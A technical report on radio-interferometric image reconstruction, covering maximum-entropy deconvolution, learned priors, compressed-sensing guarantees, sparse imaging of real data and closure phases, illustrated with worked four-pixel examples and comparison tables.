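Cornwell also simulated observations of a model galaxy. The typical error was 8.8 millijanskys per beam for Högbom's CLEAN, 4.9 for the multi-scale version, and 2.5 for maximum entropy, the smallest in this test. Both versions of CLEAN left ripples caused by poor interpolation in the gaps, though the multi-scale version's were weaker. The ripples appeared when Cornwell subtracted the true image from the reconstruction, but not in the residuals.

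## Maximum-entropy deconvolution

The maximum entropy method starts from a criterion, whereas CLEAN is a procedure. The method gives every possible image a score, called its entropy, and selects the highest-scoring image that fits the data. Building on an idea of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, J. G. Ables proposed it for astronomy in 1974, the year CLEAN appeared.

### The criterion

Write Iᵢ for the brightness of pixel i. The entropy is

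S = −Σᵢ Iᵢ ln(Iᵢ/Dᵢ)

where D is the default image, the astronomer's guess at the sky before the observation. If the total brightness is the only measurement, S is greatest when I is proportional to D. With a uniform default, that is a featureless image.

The image must also fit the data. If Fₖ is the visibility that the image predicts for measurement k, and σₖ is the noise in that measurement, the misfit is

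χ² = Σₖ |Fₖ − Vₖ|²/σₖ²

For the true sky, χ² would be close to M, the number of measured real values, because each contributes about 1. In *Maximum entropy image reconstruction*, Skilling and Bryan (1984) give the largest acceptable χ² as about M + 3.29√M at 99% confidence, which is 10,329 for 10,000 measurements. They look for the highest-entropy image whose χ² is within such a limit.

When the measurements are linear, only one image has the highest entropy among those that meet the target. If two different images tied for the highest entropy, the image halfway between them would also meet the target and would have higher entropy than either, which is impossible. The result therefore does not depend on a starting point or a tie-break, as CLEAN's can.

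### The form of the solution

Suppose first that the data are exact and include the total brightness. Any two images that fit them differ by an invisible distribution Z. If we add tZ to the image, the entropy changes at the rate

dS/dt = −Σᵢ Zᵢ ln(Iᵢ/Dᵢ) − Σᵢ Zᵢ

The second sum is zero because Z does not alter the total brightness. At the maximum the first sum must be zero too, and this holds for every invisible distribution. Each wave at an unmeasured baseline is itself an invisible distribution, so ln(I/D) contains none of these waves. The solution therefore has the form

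I = D exp(L),

where L contains only the measured Fourier components. Mathematicians call such a function band-limited. Nityananda credits this argument to Ramesh Narayan.

Noise does not change the form. Skilling and Bryan add Σᵢ Iᵢ to the entropy, so that the maximum without any data is D itself, and balance entropy against misfit with a multiplier λ. The condition for a maximum becomes

ln(Iᵢ/Dᵢ) = −λ ∂χ²/∂Iᵢ

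The right-hand side is a sum of measured waves, each multiplied by its residual Vₖ − Fₖ and divided by σₖ², so L is a dirty image made from the residuals.

A small example shows what the exponential does. Imagine a sky that is a circle, with position x measured in degrees and an average brightness of 1. The array measures only V₀ and the broadest wave, V₁, which is 0.7 times as strong as V₀. The dirty image is 1 + 1.4 cos x. With a uniform default, the maximum entropy image is proportional to exp(2 cos x):

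| | Dirty image | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest brightness | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Lowest brightness | −0.4 | 0.06 |
| Width of peak at half height | 164° | 98° |
| V₂/V₀ (not measured) | 0 | 0.30 |
| V₃/V₀ (not measured) | 0 | 0.09 |

The entropy image I = exp(L) is positive because exponentials are positive. Its peak is sharper and its background flatter because a small ripple δ in L changes the brightness I by about δI, which is large where the image is bright and nearly zero where it is dark. The new frequencies come from the higher terms of the series exp(L) = 1 + L + L²/2 + …, since squaring cos x produces cos 2x, cubing it produces cos 3x, and so on.

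Amplifying ripples at high brightness is a drawback for objects with a sharp edge, such as a planet. Nityananda reports that early simulations of such objects showed stronger ripples on the bright side of the edge. Putting the edge into the default image helps, because the exponential then only has to represent the ratio I/D.

### The four pixels again

The four-pixel array of the earlier sections misses only one pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1). With a uniform default, the condition for a maximum is ln I₀ − ln I₁ + ln I₂ − ln I₃ = 0, or I₀I₂ = I₁I₃. Combining this with the equations for V₀ and V₁ gives an explicit estimate of the missing component:

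V₂ = Re(V₁²)/V₀

For the ambiguous data, V₀ = 2 and V₁ = 0, maximum entropy gives V₂ = 0 and the image (½, ½, ½, ½), rather than either of the two-point skies that CLEAN produced.

The formula gives the correct V₂ for a single source in any of the four pixels, but fails for (1, 0, 1, 0), the sum of two such sources. Like CLEAN, the method is not linear, so reconstructing two data sets separately and adding the images can give a different result from reconstructing the summed data.

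A different default changes the answer. If D is (9, 1, 9, 1), the ambiguous data give (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1), and the pattern comes entirely from the default. An astronomer with good reason to expect sources in pixels 0 and 2 can make that expectation explicit in the default, much as a CLEAN user draws a window, and takes the same risk if the expectation is wrong.

### Computing the image

In 1978, Gull and Daniell used a simple iteration based on the equation for the solution. They calculated the gradient of χ² for the current image, inserted it into I = D exp(−λ ∂χ²/∂I), and repeated with the new image. Every iterate is positive, and bright peaks grow quickly. However, Skilling and Bryan describe the iteration as erratic and unstable. Gull and Daniell had to mix each new image with the previous one, sometimes in such small proportions that progress effectively stopped. Climbing directly along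 the gradient is no better, because steps large enough to build the peaks push faint pixels below zero, where the entropy is undefined.

Skilling and Bryan's own algorithm works as follows:

1. Calculate the visibilities of the current image and the gradients of S and χ².
2. Multiply each gradient by the image, pixel by pixel, so that bright pixels can change more than faint ones.
3. Construct a few further search directions from the curvature of χ², and approximate S and χ² by quadratic functions of the distance moved along each direction.
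4. Find the combination of directions that brings χ² towards its target with the greatest entropy, while limiting Σ(δIᵢ)²/Iᵢ to between about 0.1 and 0.5 of the total brightness.
5. Repeat until χ² reaches the target and the gradients of S and χ² are parallel, which is the condition for a maximum.

The limit in step 4 protects faint pixels from large changes without holding back the bright ones. Skilling and Bryan call this way of measuring distance the most important key to a robust algorithm. Their program used fast Fourier transforms to convert between images and visibilities, so it could process million-pixel images in 1984.

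The solution has a systematic error that no algorithm can remove. L, a dirty image of the residuals, must be positive wherever I exceeds D and negative wherever I is below D. The fit is therefore always too low on the peaks and too high in the background, whereas true noise would not be correlated with the image. Nityananda and Narayan (1982), in *Maximum entropy image reconstruction*, call the χ² approach biased for this reason. They suggest fitting the noisy data exactly and accepting some noise in the image. In a later lecture, Nityananda recommends adding the residuals back at the end, as CLEAN does, which corrects most of the bias.

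### Inference or penalty?

Supporters of the method have claimed that entropy is much more than a convenient choice. Jaynes hoped to unite physics, communication theory and statistics in one scheme of inference. Gull and Daniell treated S as the logarithm of a prior probability, so that the maximum entropy image is the most probable one given the data. Skilling and Bryan called the method "the only consistent way of selecting a single image", relying on a proof by Shore and Johnson that only entropy avoids adding correlations between pixels that the data do not require. They also interpreted S as the uncertainty about where the next photon will come from, which makes the chosen image the least committal one.

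Other astronomers treated entropy as a useful formula with no special status. In 1978 Högbom and Subrahmanya each described it as a penalty function that discourages undesirable images. Nityananda and Narayan found the philosophical arguments unsatisfactory and concluded that the method is a form of model-fitting. Their review, *Maximum entropy image restoration in astronomy* (1986), extended the analysis. An ATNF guide, based on a 1988 article by Cornwell, says that the quantity has "nothing to do with physical entropy" and simply produces a positive image with a compressed range of values.

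Nityananda and Narayan mainly argue that a family of functions has the same useful properties. If any function f(I) replaces −I ln I in the derivation and the default is uniform, the slope f′(I) is band-limited, and a ripple δ in that slope changes the brightness by δ/|f″(I)|. If the curvature |f″| shrinks as I grows, peaks sharpen and backgrounds flatten. They discuss −I ln I, ln I and √I, and call the last "equally good".

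The sky (1.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) shows how much the choice matters. The four-pixel array measures V₀ = 1.4 and V₁ = 1. Positivity allows any V₂ between 0.6 and 1.4, and the true value is 1.

| Entropy of a pixel | Band-limited quantity | Shape of a peak | Estimate of V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −I ln I | ln I | Gaussian | 0.71 |
| √I | 1/√I | Squared Lorentzian | 0.82 |
| ln I | 1/I | Lorentzian | 0.88 |

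A Lorentzian is a peak of the form 1/(1 + x²), which has broader wings than a Gaussian. All three images fit the data exactly. The logarithm comes closest to the true V₂, but if the true V₂ had been 0.7, the measurements could have been the same and −I ln I would have come closest.

Each entropy does best when its model resembles the object. In *Decoding ‘Maximum Entropy’ Deconvolution*, Le, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied the ln I form, which John Burg introduced for spectra. With it, the first two Fourier coefficients of a single Lorentzian peak are enough to reproduce the peak exactly. But a widely used algorithm of Burg's, which does not preserve the measured coefficients, made one such peak eight times too narrow, and split it in two when given one more term.

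The reconstruction also depends on the assumed total brightness, V₀. Nityananda and Narayan propose adding a constant to V₀ before the reconstruction, which they call FLOATing. In the four-pixel formula, a larger V₀ makes the estimate of V₂ smaller, so adding a very large constant and subtracting the extra background afterwards gives almost the dirty image. A moderate constant reduces the sharpening less. Interferometers usually do not measure V₀, so an astronomer has to choose a value anyway.

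These results support the penalty view, at least for images. Shore and Johnson derive entropy from a set of requirements, but the requirement about correlations is an assumption about the sky. With a uniform default, shuffling the pixels leaves S unchanged, so S does not favour images in which neighbouring pixels have similar brightness, as is commonly expected. The proof also does not provide a default image. Nityananda calls choosing a prior the weakest part of Bayesian inference and recommends testing priors in simulations by choosing a plausible sky, discarding some of its visibilities, and comparing the reconstruction with the original.

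### Nearly black objects

Maximum entropy has sometimes improved resolution or reduced noise tenfold compared with standard linear methods. In *Maximum Entropy and the Nearly Black Object*, Donoho, Johnstone, Hoch and Stern (1992) explained that these successes occurred when the object was "nearly black", meaning essentially zero in the vast majority of pixels. They proved that near-blackness is necessary for both a better signal-to-noise ratio and superresolution.

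The reason is easiest to see when there are no gaps. If an array measures every Fourier component with equal noise, the dirty image d is the true sky plus noise, and the condition for a maximum separates into one equation per pixel:

I + c ln(I/D) = d

Here c is a positive constant that sets the strength of the entropy term. A small change in d produces a change in I that is I/(I + c) times as large. With c = 1, a pixel of brightness 20 keeps about 95% of its noise, while a pixel of brightness 0.05 keeps about 5%. The total noise falls substantially only if most pixels are dark.

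Two years earlier, the same four researchers had published *Does the Maximum Entropy Method Improve Sensitivity?* In the case without gaps, the equation shows that it does not. With a uniform default, I always increases with d, so the order of the pixels from faintest to brightest stays the same. A noise spike that is brighter than a faint source in the dirty image is still brighter in the entropy image. The background looks much cleaner, but any brightness threshold for detecting sources has an equivalent in the dirty image that gives the same detections and the same false alarms.

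This argument does not cover incomplete data, where each pixel's value depends on the others and removing sidelobes can reveal a source beneath them. The near-blackness theorem also does not rule out good interpolation across gaps. Cornwell's simulated galaxy was extended, yet maximum entropy reconstructed it with a smaller error than either version of CLEAN, probably because smooth interpolation suited the galaxy.

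Donoho and colleagues add that ℓ1 minimisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute pixel values (see the next section), may exploit near-blackness even better. When the measurements have no gaps and the brightness is positive, it subtracts a constant from every pixel and sets any negative result to exactly zero, whereas entropy leaves a small positive value. The two penalties become similar when I is much larger than D, because ln(I/D) then varies slowly and I ln(I/D) is almost proportional to I. *Unbiased measurements of reconstruction fidelity of sparsely sampled magnetic resonance spectra* also notes that the methods behave alike when the noise is large.

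### Priors learned from data

In the Bayesian reading, the logarithm of an image's probability given the data is −χ²/2 plus the logarithm of its prior probability. Entropy is one formula for the log prior. Many recent methods replace it with a neural network trained on example images, which can learn that neighbouring pixels are related or that galaxies have certain shapes. These methods also produce many sample images that fit the data instead of a single best one.

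Mars, Liaudat and colleagues (2025), in *Generative imaging for radio interferometry with fast uncertainty quantification*, trained such a network on 10,000 simulated galaxies. It takes the dirty image, the dirty beam and a set of random numbers, and produces a plausible sky that varies with the random numbers. They average 32 samples to obtain the final image and use the spread between them as the uncertainty. On a simulated observation of the 30 Doradus region, which differs from the training galaxies, a version with repeated comparisons between image and data built into the network reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 46 decibels, compared with 33 for CLEAN and 31 for a version without those comparisons.

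A diffusion model can fill in unmeasured baselines using a prior learned from training images. It is a network that learns to remove noise from images, and it generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. Morales, Tolley and Poitevineau (2026), in *Radio-Interferometric Image Reconstruction with Denoising Diffusion Restoration Models*, trained one on 21,758 images of radio galaxies. At each step, their method pulls the measured Fourier components towards the data and draws the unmeasured ones "according to the prior only". The measured components still influence the others, because the network takes the whole image as input when it predicts the next version. In the four-pixel case, entropy expressed this dependence in a single formula, Re(V₁²)/V₀. Here the dependence is encoded in a network with 40 million parameters and reflects whatever the training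 galaxies had in common.

On simulated skies, Morales and colleagues found mean squared errors at least ten times smaller than CLEAN's. The samples were less successful as a guide to uncertainty. The researchers divided the squared error in each pixel by the variance between samples, a ratio that should average no more than about 1. The average was 0.8 for the dense coverage of ALMA, 1.2 for the Very Long Baseline Array in the United States, and 40.7 for the sparse coverage of the Event Horizon Telescope, where the prior had to supply the most. Typical errors for the Event Horizon Telescope were about six times as large as the spread between samples.

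Mars and colleagues checked their uncertainties differently, by correlating them with the actual errors across an example image. The correlation was 0.69 for the better version of the network. This shows that the estimated uncertainty is higher roughly where the errors are larger, but the correlation would be the same if every error bar were ten times smaller. Mars and colleagues leave testing the size of the error bars to future work.

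One such test counts how many samples fall below the true value of a pixel. Over many simulations, each count should occur equally often. If the true value lies above or below all the samples too often, the method is overconfident. *The information content of optical intensity interferometry* (2026) applies this test and a related one to a diffusion prior for images in visible light, and finds overconfidence except where the reconstructions were poor. Overconfidence can also come from the sampling method rather than the prior. *Unbiased Diffusion Variational Inversion via Principled Posterior Matching* (2026) compares black hole reconstructions and reports that one existing sampling method produced samples that varied far too little, while a new method gave a more realistic range.

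Error bars can also be corrected after training. *A plug-and-play approach with fast uncertainty quantification for weak lensing mass mapping* (2026) does this for dark matter maps using conformal prediction. The researchers set aside m simulated maps, measure how far the true value of each pixel falls outside its error bar, and adjust the bars accordingly. For a chosen error rate α, the probability that a new true value lies outside its bar is then between α − 1/(m + 1) and α, or 4% to 5% with 99 maps and α = 5%. This probability is an average over maps of the same kind as those set aside, so it is not guaranteed for any particular map or for an unfamiliar type of object.

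For an object that nobody has seen clearly, there are no true images to hold out for testing. One response is to do without a prepared training set. *Flow-based neural networks for scalable high resolution imaging of VLBI observations* (2026) uses a network to represent the range of images that fit the measurements, and reports no undue bias towards jets or rings in tests on model data. Another response is to change the prior and see which features remain. In *Event-horizon-scale Imaging of M87\*, under Different Assumptions via Deep Generative Image Priors*, Feng, Bouman and Freeman (2024) reconstructed the black hole in the galaxy M87 with four priors, trained on everyday photographs, two kinds of black hole simulation, and celebrity faces. The images looked strikingly different, but all had a ring that was brighter on one side. Neither the photographs nor the faces favour a ring, so the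 ring probably comes from the data. However, all four priors assume a compact source in the centre of the field, so their agreement cannot test that assumption.

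## Sparse-recovery theorems and how far they cover real telescopes

CLEAN looks for a sparse image greedily, and only narrow conditions guarantee that it finds the right one. In 2006 Donoho, and separately Candès, Romberg and Tao, launched a field called compressed sensing with much broader guarantees for another method, basis pursuit. It replaces the step-by-step search with one minimisation:

minimise ‖x‖₁ subject to Mx = y

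Here ‖x‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x.

### Why a small ℓ1 norm favours sparse answers

Searching directly for the list with the fewest non-zero entries is infeasible for all but tiny problems. For example, there are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ ways to place ten sources in an image of 64 by 64 pixels. Basis pursuit instead solves a linear program, which computers can do efficiently.

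The small example from the start of the report shows why minimising ‖x‖₁ tends to give sparse answers. The measurements were x₁ + x₃ = 1 and x₂ + x₃ = 1, and the lists that fit, (1 − t, 1 − t, t), form a straight line in three-dimensional space. The lists with ‖x‖₁ no larger than r fill an octahedron whose six corners lie on the axes. As r grows from zero, the octahedron expands until it touches the line. It sticks out furthest at its corners, where only one entry is non-zero, so it often touches first at a corner. Here it touches at (0, 0, 1), when r = 1. Minimising the sum of squares instead means growing a sphere, which has no corners and touches the line at (1/3, 1/3, 2/3).

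Basis pursuit does not always return the sparsest list. If x₃ contributes only 0.4 times its value to each measurement, the sparsest list that fits the data is (0, 0, 2.5), which has a norm of 2.5. The list (1, 1, 0) also fits and has a norm of 2, so basis pursuit returns it instead. A guarantee that basis pursuit finds the sparsest list therefore needs a condition on M.

### Restricted isometry

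The usual condition is the restricted isometry property. A matrix has it at order k if there is a constant δₖ below 1 such that

(1 − δₖ)‖x‖₂² ≤ ‖Mx‖₂² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖x‖₂²

for every x with at most k non-zero entries, where ‖x‖₂ is ordinary length. In other words, measuring a sparse list roughly preserves its length.

If two different k-sparse lists gave the same measurements, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries, and M would map it to zero. The left-hand inequality at order 2k rules this out. In imaging terms, an invisible distribution must have more than 2k non-zero pixels. The k-sparse solution is therefore unique, but basis pursuit is guaranteed to find it only under a slightly stronger condition. Wiaux, Jacques and colleagues (2008), in *Compressed sensing imaging techniques for radio interferometry*, quote a result by Candès that δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, or about 0.41, is enough.

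With noisy data, basis pursuit accepts any x for which ‖y − Mx‖₂ is at most ε, a limit on the noise. Its answer x* then satisfies

‖x − x*‖₂ ≤ C₁ε + C₂‖x − xₖ‖₁/√k

where xₖ keeps the k largest entries of the true x and sets the rest to zero. The first term limits how much the method can amplify noise. The second covers signals that are compressible, meaning that they have many small entries but only a few large ones. For δ₂ₖ = 0.2 the constants are 8.5 and 4.2. If k is 100 and the neglected entries have absolute values adding up to 1, they contribute at most 0.42 to the error. Without noise or neglected entries, recovery is exact.

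Nobody can check this property for a large matrix, because that would mean testing every combination of columns. Mathematicians instead prove that certain random matrices have it with overwhelming probability. If the entries of M are independent Gaussian random numbers, the number of measurements n must be of order k ln(N/k). The logarithm appears because the positions of the non-zero entries are unknown, and specifying k positions out of N takes roughly k log₂(N/k) bits.

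### Randomly chosen Fourier components

An interferometer cannot take Gaussian measurements, because every row of its measurement matrix has to be a wave. The nearest equivalent is to choose n of the N possible waves uniformly at random. Two kinds of theorem, with different guarantees, apply to this scheme when the image is sparse in pixels.

A per-signal guarantee applies to an image fixed before the waves are drawn. The draw works for that image with high probability, but it might fail for another image that is just as sparse. Under a uniform guarantee, a single draw works for every k-sparse image. The restricted isometry property gives this stronger guarantee, but the known proofs for Fourier sampling require many more measurements. The last column below omits the unknown constants and assumes k = 1,000 sources in an image of 256 by 256 pixels.

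| Measurements | Guarantee covers | Order of n | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Every k-sparse image | k ln(N/k) | 4,200 |
| Random Fourier | One fixed image | k ln N | 11,000 |
| Random Fourier | Every k-sparse image | k ln⁴N | 15 million |

The image has only 65,536 pixels, so the last theorem gives no guarantee at this size unless its constant is very small. But Wiaux and colleagues cite experiments in which three to five measurements per significant entry were enough.

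A per-signal guarantee would be enough for an astronomer, who images one sky at a time. But the guarantee's probability is calculated over randomly drawn baselines, and a real telescope's baselines are not random.

### Baselines on tracks

As the Earth turns, baselines trace ellipses rather than sampling random points. Garsden, Girard and colleagues (2014), in *LOFAR sparse image reconstruction*, acknowledge that the compressed-sensing theorem does not strictly apply to such data. Wiaux and colleagues suggested randomly moving telescopes during an observation or randomly varying the integration times. McEwen and Wiaux (2011), in their review *Compressed Sensing for Radio Interferometric Imaging*, note that early tests assumed random coverage, with every measured frequency falling exactly on a grid.

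In *Optimal Arrays for Compressed Sensing in Snapshot-Mode Radio Interferometry*, Fannjiang (2013) measured how much the antenna layout matters. She simulated 27 antennas observing random point sources in a 60 by 60 image, without Earth rotation, and reconstructed the images with orthogonal matching pursuit. Reconstruction always succeeded with up to about 200 sources when the antennas were scattered uniformly at random, but only up to about 100 with the Y-shaped layout of the Very Large Array. Shifting the three outermost antennas on each arm of the Y sideways by small random distances raised its limit to about 200. An earlier study by Wenger and colleagues found that random baselines did worse than the Very Large Array's, a result Fannjiang considers hard to reconcile with the theory.

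Even the Y did far better than its guarantee. Unlike restricted isometry, the condition (2k − 1)μ < 1 from the section on CLEAN is easy to check. But 27 antennas give only 351 visibilities, and no 351 by 3,600 matrix can have a coherence μ below about 0.05. So for an image of this size, the condition cannot guarantee recovery of more than ten sources, however the antennas are arranged.

### What ℓ1 adds to positivity

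Brightness cannot be negative, so the ℓ1 norm of an image is its total brightness. If the array has measured that total, V₀, every non-negative image that fits the data has the same norm. In the four-pixel example from the earlier sections, the skies (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (½, ½, ½, ½) all fit the data and have a norm of 2, so basis pursuit cannot distinguish between them. An image with negative pixels that also fits the data would have a larger norm, so minimising ℓ1 here only enforces positivity.

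The norm does matter when V₀ is unknown, as it usually is. If the four-pixel array measures only V₁ = 1, then (1, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1, 1) both fit. Basis pursuit with a positivity constraint returns the first because its total is 1 instead of 5. This is correct for a point source on a dark sky, but if the background is real, the method wrongly removes it.

In simulations by Wiaux and colleagues, the first to apply compressed sensing to radio imaging, reconstructions improved when the algorithm used information about the sky beyond its sparsity. The first test used 30 artificial skies, each a 256 by 256 pixel image containing 100 small elongated blobs, and noise-free random samples of 5% to 25% of the Fourier components. Basis pursuit on the pixels was faster than CLEAN and gave images of similar quality. Adding a positivity constraint improved the images significantly. The second test used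 the faint pattern that hypothetical cosmic strings would leave in the microwave background. Ordinary basis pursuit again roughly matched CLEAN, and a prior built from simulated strings gave better results.

### Extended sources and the coherence barrier

A galaxy or nebula fills too many pixels for its image to be sparse in the pixel basis, but the image may be sparse in wavelets, which are short ripples, each with its own position and scale. Astronomers write the image as x = Ψα, where the columns of Ψ are wavelets, and minimise ‖α‖₁ instead of ‖x‖₁. In the simplest system, Haar wavelets, one coefficient records the average of the image and the others record differences between neighbouring blocks.

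This change breaks the tie in the four-pixel example. The uniform sky has one non-zero Haar coefficient and a norm of 1, while each two-point sky has a norm of about 2.4. Wavelet sparsity therefore selects the uniform sky, as maximum entropy did, and would be equally wrong if the true sky had two points.

It also removes the guarantee for random sampling. The number of measurements required grows with Nμ², where μ is now the coherence between waves and wavelets. This is the largest absolute inner product of any unit wave with any unit wavelet. For waves and pixels, Nμ² is 1, the lowest possible value. But the coarsest Haar pattern, the average, is the same as the zero-frequency wave, so μ is 1 and the required number exceeds N. *On Asymptotic Incoherence and its Implications for Compressed Sensing of Inverse Problems* (Jones, Adcock and Hansen, 2014) calls this the coherence barrier.

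A uniform glow illustrates the barrier. It has one non-zero coefficient, so it is as sparse as an image can be, and it contributes only to the visibility V₀. A random draw of n out of N frequencies includes V₀ with probability n/N, so an array sampling at random would have to measure 95% of all frequencies to recover the glow with 95% probability.

The obvious remedy is to deliberately measure more of the low frequencies and fewer of the high ones. Most arrays already do this to some extent, because they have many more short baselines than long ones. When Fannjiang represented images by blocks of cosine waves instead of pixels, arrays concentrated towards the centre beat uniformly random ones on every source she tried. For the galaxy M87, the relative error was 0.2% for a concentrated array, 0.9% for the Y and 29% for the uniform array, even though the concentrated array had more than twice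 the coherence of the uniform one. Coherence could not predict which array would do best because it measures only the worst overlap.

Interferometers do not measure the lowest spatial frequencies, which leaves a hole in the middle of their coverage. *Demystifying image-recovery from radio interferometers* (2026) calls large-scale diffuse structure fundamentally unrecoverable from standard observations. A sparse penalty can fill the hole with plausible values, but the data do not determine what belongs there.

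A wide field of view, which complicates imaging with real telescopes, helps recover images that are sparse in wavelets. In a wide field, the component of the baseline that points towards the source multiplies the sky by an oscillating pattern before the Fourier transform. McEwen and Wiaux (2010), in *Compressed sensing for wide-field radio interferometric imaging*, explain that this spreads each wavelet over more frequencies and so lowers the coherence. It doesn't help with images that are sparse in pixels, because their coherence is already minimal. The simulations in the paper also gave every baseline the same component towards the source, which a real array would not have.

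### The flip test

Medical scanners also measure Fourier components, and sampling low frequencies densely has long given good images from few measurements there. One might credit the wavelet sparsity of the images. Jones and colleagues describe a test of that explanation:

1. Take a known image and list its wavelet coefficients from coarse to fine.
2. Simulate measurements with a sampling pattern that works well, and reconstruct the coefficients by minimising their ℓ1 norm.
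3. Reverse the original list, so that the large coarse coefficients land in the places of fine ones.
4. Treat the reversed list as a new image. Measure it at exactly the same frequencies and reconstruct it in the same way.
5. Reverse the reconstructed list to restore the order, and compare the result with the original image.

Reversing a list changes neither the number of non-zero entries nor their sizes, so both terms of the stable-recovery bound are the same in steps 2 and 4. If the matrix had the restricted isometry property, the bound would guarantee equally good results. On a brain scan of 512 by 512 pixels, the first reconstruction was good and the second was poor. The matrix therefore lacks the property at the sparsity of real images, and the success of the first reconstruction must depend on where the large coefficients are. *On the absence of the RIP in real-world applications of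 compressed sensing* (2014) extends this finding to a range of applications, including radio interferometry.

Shuffling the coefficients only within each scale does little harm, because recovery depends on how many large coefficients each scale has, not on their exact positions.

*Structure dependent sampling in compressed sensing* (Poon, 2015) compares two signals of length 1,024, each with exactly 100 non-zero coefficients in a Haar system. Both were measured at the same 130 frequencies, the 41 lowest and 89 chosen at random from the rest. Basis pursuit recovered the first signal exactly, but the second, which had more of its large coefficients at fine scales, had an error of 35%. Choosing all 130 frequencies at random gave poor results for both signals. Using only the 130 lowest reconstructed the first signal poorly, so it had needed the scattered high frequencies too.

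### Sparsity in levels

The replacement theory counts non-zero coefficients scale by scale. Let kₗ be the number at scale l. Divide the frequencies into bands, with Nⱼ frequencies in band j, and measure nⱼ of them at random. One fixed image is then recoverable with probability at least 1 − p if, up to a constant,

nⱼ ≥ Nⱼ (Σₗ μⱼₗ kₗ) ln(1/p) ln N

for every band. The local coherence μⱼₗ measures how strongly band j overlaps with scale l.

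Jones and colleagues proved that for a standard family of one-dimensional wavelets, the largest squared overlap beyond the Nth frequency shrinks in proportion to 1/N, a property they call asymptotic incoherence. Waves and wavelets resemble each other closely at coarse scales and less at finer ones. In a high band, the factor Nⱼ then roughly cancels the small overlap, so the number of measurements depends mainly on the number of large coefficients at similar scales. In natural images, the proportion of large coefficients falls at finer scales. The theory therefore prescribes complete coverage at low frequencies and increasingly sparse random coverage at higher ones, which is close to what practitioners had found by trial and error.

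*Compressed sensing with local structure* (2016) adds uniform guarantees for all images with given numbers of coefficients at each scale. But Adcock, Hansen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized sampling*, point out that no sampling pattern can be best for all sparse images, because the best pattern depends on how the coefficients are distributed. Compressed sensing also needs substantially fewer measurements only as the pixels get finer, because a coarse image is neither sparse nor incoherent enough to gain much.

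This comes closer to a real telescope than the original theorems did, since having many short baselines and few long ones roughly matches the prescription. But the theory also requires random sampling within each band and complete sampling of the lowest band, whereas a telescope's baselines lie on tracks and leave a hole in the lowest band. The theory therefore makes good wavelet images less surprising, but doesn't guarantee that any particular image is accurate.

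### Sparse imaging on real data

Astronomers have therefore judged these methods mostly by results. Garsden and colleagues built a sparse reconstruction into the imaging software of LOFAR, a low-frequency array centred in the Netherlands. They used a wavelet system suited to round objects and tested it on a real six-hour observation of the radio galaxy Cygnus A:

| | CLEAN | Multi-scale CLEAN | Sparse reconstruction |
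|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution (arcseconds) | 6.1 × 5.0 | 6.1 × 5.0 | 2.8 × 2.8 |
| Spread of residuals (janskys per beam) | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Peak divided by spread of residuals | 1,799 | 1,619 | 8,392 |

Small residuals show only that the sparse image fits the data. The better evidence is that its bright spots, filaments and holes line up with those in an earlier Very Large Array map, made at about twice the frequency with a resolution of 2.5 arcseconds.

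Part of the gain in resolution arises only because CLEAN deliberately blurs its components at the end and the sparse method does not. A simulation of two neighbouring point sources suggests that the rest is real. Without noise, the sparse method separated sources 1.25 arcminutes apart, whereas CLEAN's components, even before blurring, did not clearly separate until the sources were 2.5 arcminutes apart. The advantage disappeared when the signal was less than about five times the noise. On a grid of 100 simulated point sources, CLEAN measured brightness more accurately, with a mean error of 19 janskys against 29 for the sparse method, as expected when the sky exactly matches CLEAN's assumption of point sources.

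In *Robust sparse image reconstruction of radio interferometric observations with PURIFY*, Pratley, McEwen and colleagues (2016) also report that PURIFY produced better images than CLEAN from real observations with the Very Large Array and the Australia Telescope Compact Array.

Sparsity has since become one option among several. *SIFARI* (2026) describes regularised maximum likelihood, a family of methods that minimise the misfit to the data plus penalties expressing assumptions about the source, which can include an ℓ1 norm. It also finds CLEAN's assumptions restrictive for modern data, partly because users may have to draw masks around emission whose extent they do not yet know. Much current work is about scale. For example, *A distributed resource-adaptive implementation of the widefield radio-interferometric measurement model* (2026) spreads the calculation of wide-field visibilities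 over many processors. CLEAN remains in use, and *Accelerating the CLEAN algorithm of radio interferometry with convex optimization* (2025) uses some of the mathematics behind basis pursuit to make it faster.

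## Antenna errors, closure quantities and the tests of the M87 ring

The methods described so far assume that random noise is the only error in each measured visibility, but the atmosphere and the antennas also distort the signal. At the Event Horizon Telescope's wavelength of 1.3 mm, a delay of 0.65 mm in the air above one site reverses the wave's phase, and this delay changes rapidly. Antennas can also point slightly off the source or lose focus. The array's dish in Mexico had both problems when it observed M87, because it started in the evening, when it was still warped by the day's heat.

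Most of these errors belong to a single antenna, so astronomers describe them with one unknown complex number per antenna, its gain g. Apart from noise, the visibility that antennas i and j measure is

V′ᵢⱼ = gᵢ gⱼ* Vᵢⱼ

where the star marks the complex conjugate. The length of g rescales the signal, and its angle θ shifts the phase. The measurement matrix now contains unknown numbers, so astronomers face a milder form of the unknown-dictionary problem.

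### Combinations that cancel the errors

Write ψᵢⱼ for the phase of the true visibility. The measured phase is ψᵢⱼ + θᵢ − θⱼ. Adding the measured phases around a triangle of antennas gives

(ψ₁₂ + θ₁ − θ₂) + (ψ₂₃ + θ₂ − θ₃) + (ψ₃₁ + θ₃ − θ₁) = ψ₁₂ + ψ₂₃ + ψ₃₁

When astronomers add the phases measured around a triangle of three antennas, each antenna's phase error appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. They call this sum the closure phase, and Jennison described it in 1958.

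If three equally spaced antennas on a line observe the four-pixel sky of the earlier sections, both neighbouring pairs measure V₁ and the outer pair measures V₂. The closure phase is then twice the phase of V₁ minus the phase of V₂, modulo 360°.

| Sky | Phase of V₁ | Phase of V₂ | Closure phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0, 0) | −26.6° | 0° | −53.1° |
| (0, 2, 1, 0) | −116.6° | 180° | −53.1° |
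| (1, 2, 0, 0) | −63.4° | 180° | 53.1° |

The first two skies contain the same pair of sources in different places and have the same closure phase. In the third, the brighter source is on the other side, so the closure phase changes sign. A 40° phase error at the middle antenna raises the phase of one measurement of V₁ by 40° and lowers that of the other by 40°, so the closure phase stays the same.

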